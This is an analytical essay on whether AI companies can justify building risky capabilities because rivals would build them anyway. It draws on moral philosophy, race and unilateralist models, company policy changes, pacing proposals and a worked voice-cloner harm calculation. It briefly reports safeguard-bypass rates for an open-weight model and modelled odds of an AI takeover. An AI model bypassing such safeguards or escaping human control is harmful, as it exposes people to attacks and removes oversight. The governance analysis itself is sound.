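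His argument also fits people better than companies, because it depends on what a person can live with having done. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI towards systems that people may be unable to control. Anthropic can hire another researcher, just as the laboratory could hire another chemist. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, his colleague Evan Hubinger agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger still leads alignment science at Anthropic and believes the company is trying its best.

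Williams considers whether George's decision might influence others, and dismisses the idea because such an effect depends on how public the act is and who performs it, and George is not in a public enough position. But when a leading AI company declines to build something, its competitors, customers and regulators hear about it, so influence on others could be the largest consequence of its decision.

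### What small contributions add up to

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, starts with a similar weapons scientist, who says truthfully that somebody else will do the work if he does not. Glover observes that if this excuse is good enough, it would also justify a hired killer or a gas chamber guard at Belsen, since someone else will always take such jobs. Unlike Williams, he thinks consequences should settle the matter, so he looks for consequences that the excuse leaves out.

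Glover separates the claim that an act makes no difference from the claim that it makes only a tiny one. In his example, a hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are having lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. Later they have moral doubts, so on the next raid each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes that he has harmed no one, but the villagers have still lost all 10,000 beans. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each contributor has caused a share of it, even if the share is too small to notice. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of ethics course notes, puts each bandit's share at one villager's lunch.

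Glover calls this the principle of divisibility. Fraud is more like his example of the beans than like an election. If fifty voice-cloning services together help fraudsters so much that banks stop serving customers by telephone, a company that runs one of them has caused about a fiftieth of that loss. The principle does not apply to an election because the outcome is all or nothing, so a vote that doesn't change the winner has no direct effect.

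The principle does not help George, because if he turns the job down, another chemist will take it and the total harm will stay the same or grow. A safety team therefore needs to know whether its company's product would add to the harm or only take another product's place. Software products mostly add to it, since a company can sell a voice cloner even if a competitor already does, whereas only one chemist can fill George's post. Published weights are an exception, because once anyone can download a good cloner without safeguards, a second one gives fraudsters very little they don't already have.

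For cases like George's, Glover relies on side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, which the other candidate might never have done. His refusal may make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job meaning to work slowly, he will have to deceive his employer constantly, and Glover doubts that people can confine such dishonesty to one part of their lives.

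Glover uses the term "spirals" for side effects that reinforce themselves. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Races between AI companies can also spiral, because each launch gives the others a reason to hurry. One company's refusal to build a capability could start a spiral in which others slow down too, but Glover admits that people often can't tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will move.

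Glover also admits that side effects aren't always a strong enough reason to refuse. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. Refusing anyway, to avoid personal guilt at other people's expense, strikes him as too much concern for oneself. He recalls a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel uses an onion to pull a wicked woman out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away because it is *her* onion, and the onion breaks. Glover says we can admire someone who refuses on principle and still think the refusal was a mistake.

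An engineer deciding whether to work on the voice cloner can reasonably rely on Williams's argument, but a safety team advising a company needs reasons like Glover's, because the executives will ask what refusing would change.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition to build the first powerful AI could affect safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

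Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win, so it gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*). If that figure is above 1, the equilibrium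 is complete safety. As *n* grows, *s* falls, because each team is less likely to win, and its own carelessness can cause a disaster only if it wins.

When teams know their own capabilities but not each other's, the weak ones cut corners to compensate. When everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins and pays attention only to its lead over the second strongest. It sets its safety at that lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

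| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Four teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. They can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field is then more likely to produce a strong winner that did not need to cut corners. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Surprisingly, knowing more about rivals tends to increase it, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind drops precautions it would otherwise have kept.

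The model's results contradict the premise that a refusal changes nothing else. If one of five equally matched teams with full enmity drops out, the chance of disaster falls by between six and ten percentage points, even though the other four keep racing. This may not hold for real companies, because all the teams in the model are equally inclined to take precautions, and the departure of an unusually careful team could make the outcome worse. The model also assumes that the first team to finish gets all the benefit. That might be true of a race to build an AI that can run its own research, but several companies can sell voice cloners at the same time.

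Saunders advises companies to keep accurate intelligence on their rivals. In the model, a leader who discovers a large enough lead takes every precaution. A company with good reason to suspect that its rival is far behind should therefore check, even if knowledge can make races more dangerous.

### Five developers and one mistake

Even if every company wanted only what was best for the world, one might build something harmful by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can act alone and each judges independently whether the act would do good. If the act is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who mistakenly thinks it would do good. When each of *N* members has a probability *p* of making that mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

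If five developers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous capability safe, the chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance that at least one builds it is therefore about 41%. With ten developers, it would be about 65%.

A company deciding whether to refuse should count only the other four developers, so the product manager would be wrong to take this as proof that somebody will build the capability anyway. The chance that at least one of the four builds it is 34%. On these numbers, "a competitor will build it anyway" would be wrong 66% of the time, and in those cases the capability would not exist unless this company created it. In a field of twenty developers, the claim would be right 86% of the time.

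The calculation assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent. AI companies read the same research, use some of the same outside testers and hire each other's staff, so they may well make the same mistakes. If all five always did, the chance that somebody builds would fall back to 10%, but then a company that judged the danger correctly could expect the others to do so too. Profit raises the chance, because a company that expects to earn money from a cloner will be more willing to call it safe than the members of the imagined group, who care only about the common good.

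Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence and discuss it. If they can't, each could ask how good the act is likely to be, assuming that everyone else has judged it harmful. In one of their examples, estimates typically err by about 1 unit. A member of a pair should then act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54 units, and a member of a group of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. An AI company that learns that several capable rivals considered a product and decided not to build it should therefore ask what they noticed.

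The same reasoning also counts against safety teams. When any one member can block a good project, the most pessimistic member has too much influence, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council. If any of five reviewers could stop a harmless product, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly calling it dangerous, they would stop it 41% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues also describe how fear of a competitor led the physicist Joseph Rotblat to share an idea he had kept secret. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and resolved to tell nobody. Other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the American-led Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

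### Safety promises that depend on rivals

AI companies have written the argument into their policies. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than the product manager's argument because a forecast about a rival would not meet them, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

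Anthropic went further by dropping a pledge in its original 2023 policy not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. The new policy took effect on 24 February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's explanation that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would "set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

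Anthropic makes a stronger claim than the product manager does, that pausing alone could make the world less safe. To support it, Anthropic needs to show that its presence among the leading companies restrains the others or produces safety research that they use. The research benefit is plausible when any company can copy the work, but it is harder to show that Anthropic slows the others down, since a strong competitor also gives them a reason to speed up.

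People who follow Anthropic disagree about whether it broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that earlier versions of the policy always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of the post quoted an earlier description of such pledges, which said that a company would delay development if necessary, and thought it would be odd to read into it an unstated exception for cases where rivals don't delay. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by TheZvi, treats the change as a matter of trust and notes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated it, was not at Anthropic when the company made the commitments.

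*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, narrowly sides with Anthropic. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment it won't follow, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Both the February version of the RSP and the one in force since July have an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

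Seven outside reviewers found that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers were grading nine companies for the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that they called these changes "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still came first, with a C+. Mistral, a French company that received a failing grade, complained that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights. It said that a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is also a danger.

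Several of the reviewers are well-known critics of the industry, and they graded the companies mostly on public documents. Even so, the change in the pause commitments is on record. The change resembles one of Glover's downward spirals, because each company that weakens its promise gives the others better evidence that a competitor will build anyway.

### Pause, pace or press on

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development. The signatories accept that competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced.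 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped with the petition's wording.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for slowing AI development without stopping it. He defines pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. He proposes that companies let evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else, so Amodei thinks a company can usefully take some steps alone.

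In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also describes how a careful company can influence its rivals. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few have done so, those companies take more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, and he acknowledges its main drawback: a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the field.

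The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). American negotiators should then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States should resume development, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so slowing down at home would not be enough.

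US officials have used China as a reason not to pause at all. In September, according to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause" and said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. The fear is reasonable, given how much military and economic power the leader might gain. But Bessent was predicting what China would do, and Lifland's plan is partly a way to find out. The White House has since agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This shows that the two governments can agree on something, but not that China would pause.

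Other critics want one leading company to shut down and announce that it did so because nobody knows how to make its product safe. They think politicians would struggle to ignore a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars closing itself, and other companies would find it harder to say that coordination is impossible. One objection is that the company most likely to do this is the one that takes safety most seriously, so its safety research would end too. Supporters reply that it could instead spend its whole budget on persuading others to slow down and on safety research using existing models. Another objection is that the public might conclude the company closed because it was losing money. Saunders considers a shutdown unrealistic and unhelpful, and would rather a company stopped making its models more capable and worked on making existing ones more reliable.

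All these people except Bessent think the industry should slow down, and they disagree mostly about who will follow whom. There is little evidence on this. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced in November that it would delay training its next model. Investors evidently don't punish all restraint, but a short delay costs a company much less than a refusal.

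The argument about China matters much less for narrow products. A country that fell behind in voice cloning would lose some sales and perhaps some film-dubbing work, but it would not lose a war as a result. A product manager who uses Bessent's reasoning to justify building the voice cloner should have to explain what the United States would lose by falling behind.

### Evidence about a particular rival

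To show that a rival will build the capability, the product manager should name the rival and say what it has done. The best evidence is a working product on sale or published model weights. A demo that outsiders have used, or a large purchase of suitable recordings, is less convincing but still useful. A job advertisement for speech engineers is weak evidence, because the rival could want them to build software that reads text aloud. The safety team should also ask whether the rival began before it heard of the company's plans, and whether it could finish without copying the company's work. If it couldn't, the company's project is part of the reason the rival will build the capability.

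Claims about the rival's carelessness need testing too. Someone can try to clone a colleague's voice without permission on the rival's service and compare the result with the company's proposed safeguards. If the company says its product would reduce the harm, it should show that fraudsters would lose access to the rival's, for example because a telephone network or an app store would stop carrying it. A forecast that patients will prefer the company's product doesn't show this.

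The company could also ask rivals and regulators whether its refusal would influence them, since it cannot otherwise know that refusing would change nothing. A rival might willingly hold back if it knew that others would, and a regulator might be waiting for one company to say that a product is too dangerous to sell. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support, so the company needs to involve lawyers before it discusses with competitors what not to build.

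If the company goes ahead because of a rival, it should follow Saunders's advice and write down beforehand what would make it stop. For the voice cloner, the condition might be that the rival cancels its project or is still a year from release. Without such a condition, the project can continue even after the rival has given up.

Suppose that another developer publishes the weights of a voice cloner that works from five seconds of speech, and that testers remove its safeguards in an afternoon. Banks and telephone companies confirm that fraudsters are already using it, and the developer does not intend to withdraw it. The argument is sound for this capability, because refusing to build a similar cloner would prevent very little fraud. It would not justify building software whose purpose is to violate people's rights, such as a program that undresses strangers in photographs, because a company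 that sells one is responsible for its own victims whatever its rivals sell. The argument also gives the company no positive reason to build a voice cloner. Since a free one is already available, the company might do more for the patient's father by using that cloner's output to train software that warns him when a voice on the telephone is fake.

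## Putting numbers on harm, benefit and delay

Usually a rival's voice cloner is still some months from release, and the two companies would eventually share the users. Whether refusing to build one does any good then depends on how long the rival will take, how dangerous each product is and who would use which. A safety team can put rough numbers on all three.

The safety team estimates the net harm over a fixed period if the company builds the capability, then subtracts the net harm over the same period if it does not. Net harm is the harm to everyone affected minus the benefit to them, whichever company's product is responsible. If the difference is positive, building is worse than declining. Benefit includes what customers get for their money, such as a patient keeping her own voice, but not the company's revenue, which is only a transfer from those customers.

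### The inputs

The team needs seven figures:

- the length of the period in months, *T*;
- the harm the company's version would cause each month if it served all users, *C*;
- the harm a rival's version would cause each month if it served all users, *R*;
- the monthly benefit, *B*, which for simplicity is the same for both versions;
- the lead time in months, *L*;
- the number of months by which the company's launch would hasten rivals, *d*; and
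- the share of use that the company would take from rivals once they arrive, *s*.

The gap between *C* and *R* expresses how much safer the company's version is. If the company builds, it serves everyone for *L* − *d* months and then shares the users with its rivals:

net harm if it builds = (*L* − *d*) × (*C* − *B*) + (*T* − *L* + *d*) × (*s* × *C* + (1 − *s*) × *R* − *B*)

If the company declines, nobody has the capability for *L* months, and then the rivals serve everyone:

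net harm if it declines = (*T* − *L*) × (*R* − *B*)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives:

difference = (*L* − *d*) × (*C* − *B*) + *d* × (*R* − *B*) − (*T* − *L* + *d*) × *s* × (*R* − *C*)

The term with *C* − *B* is the net harm from the company's version while it has no competition. The term with *R* − *B* is the net harm from rivals arriving early. The subtracted term is the harm the company prevents by drawing users away from a more dangerous product. Supporters of building usually talk about the harm prevented, while opponents talk about the other two terms.

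### The voice cloner over 16 months

The figures in this example are invented. The company's voice cloner would cause $60 million of harm a month, mostly through fraud, if it served all users, and a rival's would cause $120 million. Either would bring $35 million of benefit a month. Rivals will release their cloners after four months whatever the company does, and from then on the company's would account for 30% of use.

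| Period | Net harm if the company builds ($ million) | Net harm if it declines ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 4 | 4 × (60 − 35) = 100 | 0, because nobody has a cloner |
| Months 5 to 16 | 12 × (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 120 − 35) = 12 × 67 = 804 | 12 × (120 − 35) = 1,020 |
| Total | 904 | 1,020 |

Declining to build the capability is worse by $116 million. It prevents $100 million of net harm in the first four months, but after that 30% of users are on a product that does twice as much harm, which adds 12 × 0.3 × $60 million = $216 million of harm.

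If the company would hold only 10% of use, building would cause net harm of 12 × (0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 120 − 35) = 12 × 79 = $948 million in the later months. Adding the $100 million from the first four months gives $1,048 million, so declining is now better by $28 million. If the company's share is *s*, building prevents 12 × 60 × *s* = 720*s* million dollars of harm. The two options break even when this equals the $100 million from the early months, at a share of 100/720, or about 14%.

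Now suppose the rivals would have needed seven months on their own, and the company's launch brings them forward to month 4. If the company builds at a 30% share, the total is still $904 million. If it declines, the rivals are on the market for only nine months, and the total is 9 × 85 = $765 million. Declining is better by $139 million. At this share, declining becomes the better choice once the launch speeds up rivals by more than 116/85 months, or about six weeks.

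The table below combines the two uncertainties. Every case assumes that rivals arrive after four months if the company builds. A positive figure means declining is better, and a negative figure means building is better.

| Company's share of use | Rivals would arrive after 4 months anyway | After 5 months without the launch | After 7 months without the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $28 million | $113 million | $283 million |
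| 30% | −$116 million | −$31 million | $139 million |
| 50% | −$260 million | −$175 million | −$5 million |

The share is easy to get wrong because the sales department will forecast a share of customers, while most of the harm comes from fraudsters. If 30% of patients choose the company's cloner but every fraudster chooses the rival's, the company prevents no fraud after month 4. That makes *s* close to zero for the harm, and declining is better by about $100 million. A team that can't estimate the two shares separately should at least try the calculation with a share much lower than the sales forecast.

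The result also depends on the length of the period. Over eight months instead of sixteen, with a 30% share and no hastening, building totals 100 + 4 × 67 = $368 million and declining totals 4 × 85 = $340 million. The answer changes at about nine and a half months, so anyone who sets the period after seeing the other figures can choose the conclusion. The team should set the period before seeing those figures, perhaps ending it at the furthest date for which it would trust a market forecast.

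The formula can also be applied to building the cloner without releasing it. Suppose the company keeps the cloner private and spends the four months helping banks replace their voice checks, so that the rivals' version later causes $100 million of harm a month instead of $120 million. Net harm would be 12 × (100 − 35) = $780 million, lower than if the company released the cloner or declined to build it. This assumes that nobody steals the model and that the banks would not have acted on a warning alone. If a warning would have been enough, the company could get the same result without building a cloner.

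### Counting only the extra harm

Marginal risk is the harm people can do with a capability beyond what they could do without it. The inputs *C* and *R* should be marginal because some harms predate the capability. For example, fraudsters impersonated relatives on the telephone long before voice cloning existed.

Suppose the $60 million and $120 million were totals for all telephone impersonation, and that fraudsters would take $30 million a month without any cloner. Cloning then adds only $30 million and $90 million to monthly losses. While the company's version is alone on the market, it does slightly more good than harm, with a net harm of 4 × (30 − 35) = −$20 million. With a 10% share of use and no hastening, declining goes from being $28 million better to being $92 million worse. A safety team that attributes all telephone impersonation losses to the cloner will therefore recommend declining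 in some cases where it should not.

Marginal risk also depends on which other tools criminals can get. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's models with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). Like Claude Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 can build complete software attacks without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

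Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that safeguards were barely an obstacle when it tested two other open-weight models. *R* is therefore far above *C*, which seems to favour building the careful product, but *s* may be close to zero for harmful use because attackers will prefer GLM-5.3 for the same reason that fraudsters would prefer the careless cloner. A new, well-guarded model is also harder to blame for attacks that GLM-5.3 already makes possible.

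Fasano and colleagues also report that in the five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and their analysis of GLM-5.3, defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic had given the model only to defenders it trusted. This is evidence that a lead can reduce the harm from a rival's later version. It doesn't show by how much, because finding a flaw does not repair it, and nobody knows how many of those flaws GLM-5.3's users would have found.

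The cost of an attack is informative only when compared with the cost of doing the same thing another way. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 each. To estimate the marginal risk, an analyst would also need to know how much a skilled person charges for such an attack and how long it takes. AISI's tests compared two models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and the open-weight GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. The ability to do those tasks already existed, so GLM-5.2's marginal contribution was a lower price and weaker safeguards.

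### How long the lead is

Several groups have measured how far open-weight language models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. For a safety team, this gap shows roughly how long it takes before anyone can use a capability without its developer's safeguards.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on a general index of ability and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, the score it had matched was 93 days old, and no open-weight model had done better. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on that date. Earlier releases ranged from 71 days behind for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for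 DeepSeek-R1.

The 64-day figure is the better guide to lead time, because it measures how long a particular level of ability was available only in closed models. The 93-day figure grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model. Both figures describe only levels that an open-weight model has already reached. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, scored 368 to Kimi's 337, and it was still unknown how long that lead would last.

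By Epoch AI's index, open-weight models lagged behind the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with its October 2025 estimate of about three months. The lag in cyber ability is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. The gap depended on the type of test. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On simulated networks, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. One of these networks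 requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try to tune them.

Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would explain at least some of the difference.

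These measurements need adjusting before a team uses them as *L*. They concern language models, and a voice cloner from a small company could appear on a different schedule. A closed rival may arrive before any open-weight model does. Raschka points out that developers may also have private models well ahead of their public ones. And if followers depend on what the leaders publish and sell, the measured gaps are too short. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower progress in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models whose outputs they could train on (distillation) and worse methods to steal. If that is right, *d* is above zero.

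### How much time a delay buys

A company can also slow its work instead of declining it, and forecasters have tried to estimate how much this would delay dangerous AI. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It also said that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei also proposed that the law require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

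The AI Futures Project estimated the effects with a simulation of AI research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains how the forecasters set one of the simulation's main inputs, the amount of progress needed before AI can replace a company's software engineers. Their preferred method starts with how much AI already speeds those engineers up. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the gain is 0.5. The forecasters estimate how long this gain takes to double and extrapolate to the point where people add nothing. Starting from 0.5, one doubling would make the engineers twice as fast as they would be without AI, and two would make them three times as fast.

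The later part of the simulation contains a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. A waiting period weakens the loop by making researchers work with an older model. While AI is improving slowly, a two-week-old model is almost as good as the newest one, so the wait has little effect. Once AI is improving quickly, the older model is noticeably worse, so the next model arrives later, and the one after that is delayed even more. *How to pace the US frontier* counts this as an advantage because the rule has the most effect when progress is fast and therefore dangerous.

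The published estimates use three milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability.

| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in training | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
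| 14-day wait for every model | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
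| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week delay slows progress so little because research continues in the meantime. Engineers keep running experiments and finding better methods, and the model they start training in January benefits from all of them. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the simulation's two or three days. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call the unused progress an overhang. They were discussing a limit on how well models may predict text, but an overhang also builds up whenever training stops while research continues. When the limit ends, the company can catch up quickly. Before then, somebody may leak or steal the new methods,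 which would speed up a rival.

Gould and Bostock ran their calculation in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so their figures do not independently confirm the group's. Their figures seem to be larger mainly because superintelligence comes later than the other milestones, which gives the delay more time to build up. A 14-day wait is estimated to delay the first milestone by about 14 days, the next by about 28 and superintelligence by about 37.

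Multiplying the length of each wait by the number of model generations gives a higher figure. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, more than twice the simulated 37. This method treats research as if it stopped during each wait, but Gould and Bostock explain that researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

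Amodei argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the present proposals would not gain that much time. The table's figures for the 60- to 90-day wait are also generous, because Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A real rule could be weaker. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer register each version of a model with an auditor and then use it only for safety testing until the wait is over. The developer could keep training that version, because forbidding this would create an overhang and give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

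The estimates also depend on a forecast that has been changing fast. In August 2026, the member of the AI Futures Project who expected the quickest progress gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all of the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). One reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Errors in the starting forecast partly cancel, since the simulation uses the same forecast with and without the wait. But the estimated delay grows with the speed of progress, so it can't be much more certain than the estimate of that speed.

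If only one company waits, the world may also gain less time than the company gives up. Suppose the company is 64 days ahead of a rival that does not wait, and its own rule delays it by 126 days. The rival then builds the capability first, and the world gains only 64 days. What happens after that depends on how careful the rival is.

A team has to know what people would do with the time before it can enter any of these delays in the formula as a number. An extra month is worth a lot if banks use it to replace their voice checks, but very little if they don't hear of the problem until the month is over. Waiting also carries risks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the decision to a heart patient's choice about whether to have a bypass operation. The operation could kill him at once, but without it he faces a small, slowly increasing risk of dying every day. Delaying medical AI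 might likewise cause deaths.

### What the sum cannot carry

A very unlikely catastrophe can outweigh everything else in an average. Suppose that building the voice cloner slightly raised the chance of a wave of fake calls that set off runs on several large banks and cost $200 billion. An extra chance of one in 1,000 would add $200 million to the net harm of building, enough to reverse the original $116 million advantage. An extra chance of one in 10,000 would add only $20 million, and building would still have the advantage. The break-even chance is about one in 1,700, and a company could not gather enough evidence to determine whether the actual chance was higher or lower. In biology, two careful estimates of the danger from one kind of flu experiment differed by a factor of millions.

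The problem is worse for the most capable general models. *How to pace the US frontier* illustrates a possible legal limit with an example in which a full-speed takeoff lasts a year and a half and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that regulation could reduce this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, and calculates that three companies could then each run a risk of roughly 1% a month. Over 17 months, their combined risk would reach about 40%, because 1 − 0.99⁵¹ is about 0.4. The AI Futures Project contrasts the figure with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

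There is no sensible way to put a price on the permanent loss of human control. Any price a team invents will outweigh the revenue, the benefits to patients and the harm from fraud, so the result will depend almost entirely on the probability assigned to that loss. It is better to leave such outcomes out of the sum, judge them by their severity and reversibility, and set a limit on their acceptable probability before looking at the benefits.

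Smaller harms can be hard to price too. After the fraudster's call, the patient's father may stop answering the phone even when his daughter is really the one calling. A woman whose colleagues have heard a fake sexual recording of her has lost something that a bank can't refund. It is no easier to price a benefit such as a dying man being able to read to his grandchildren in his own voice. A team can count these people without giving them a price. Executives learn more from "About 4,000 patients a year would keep their voices, and about 900 people would be victims of fake recordings" (these numbers are invented too) than from a dollar figure that doesn't show either group.

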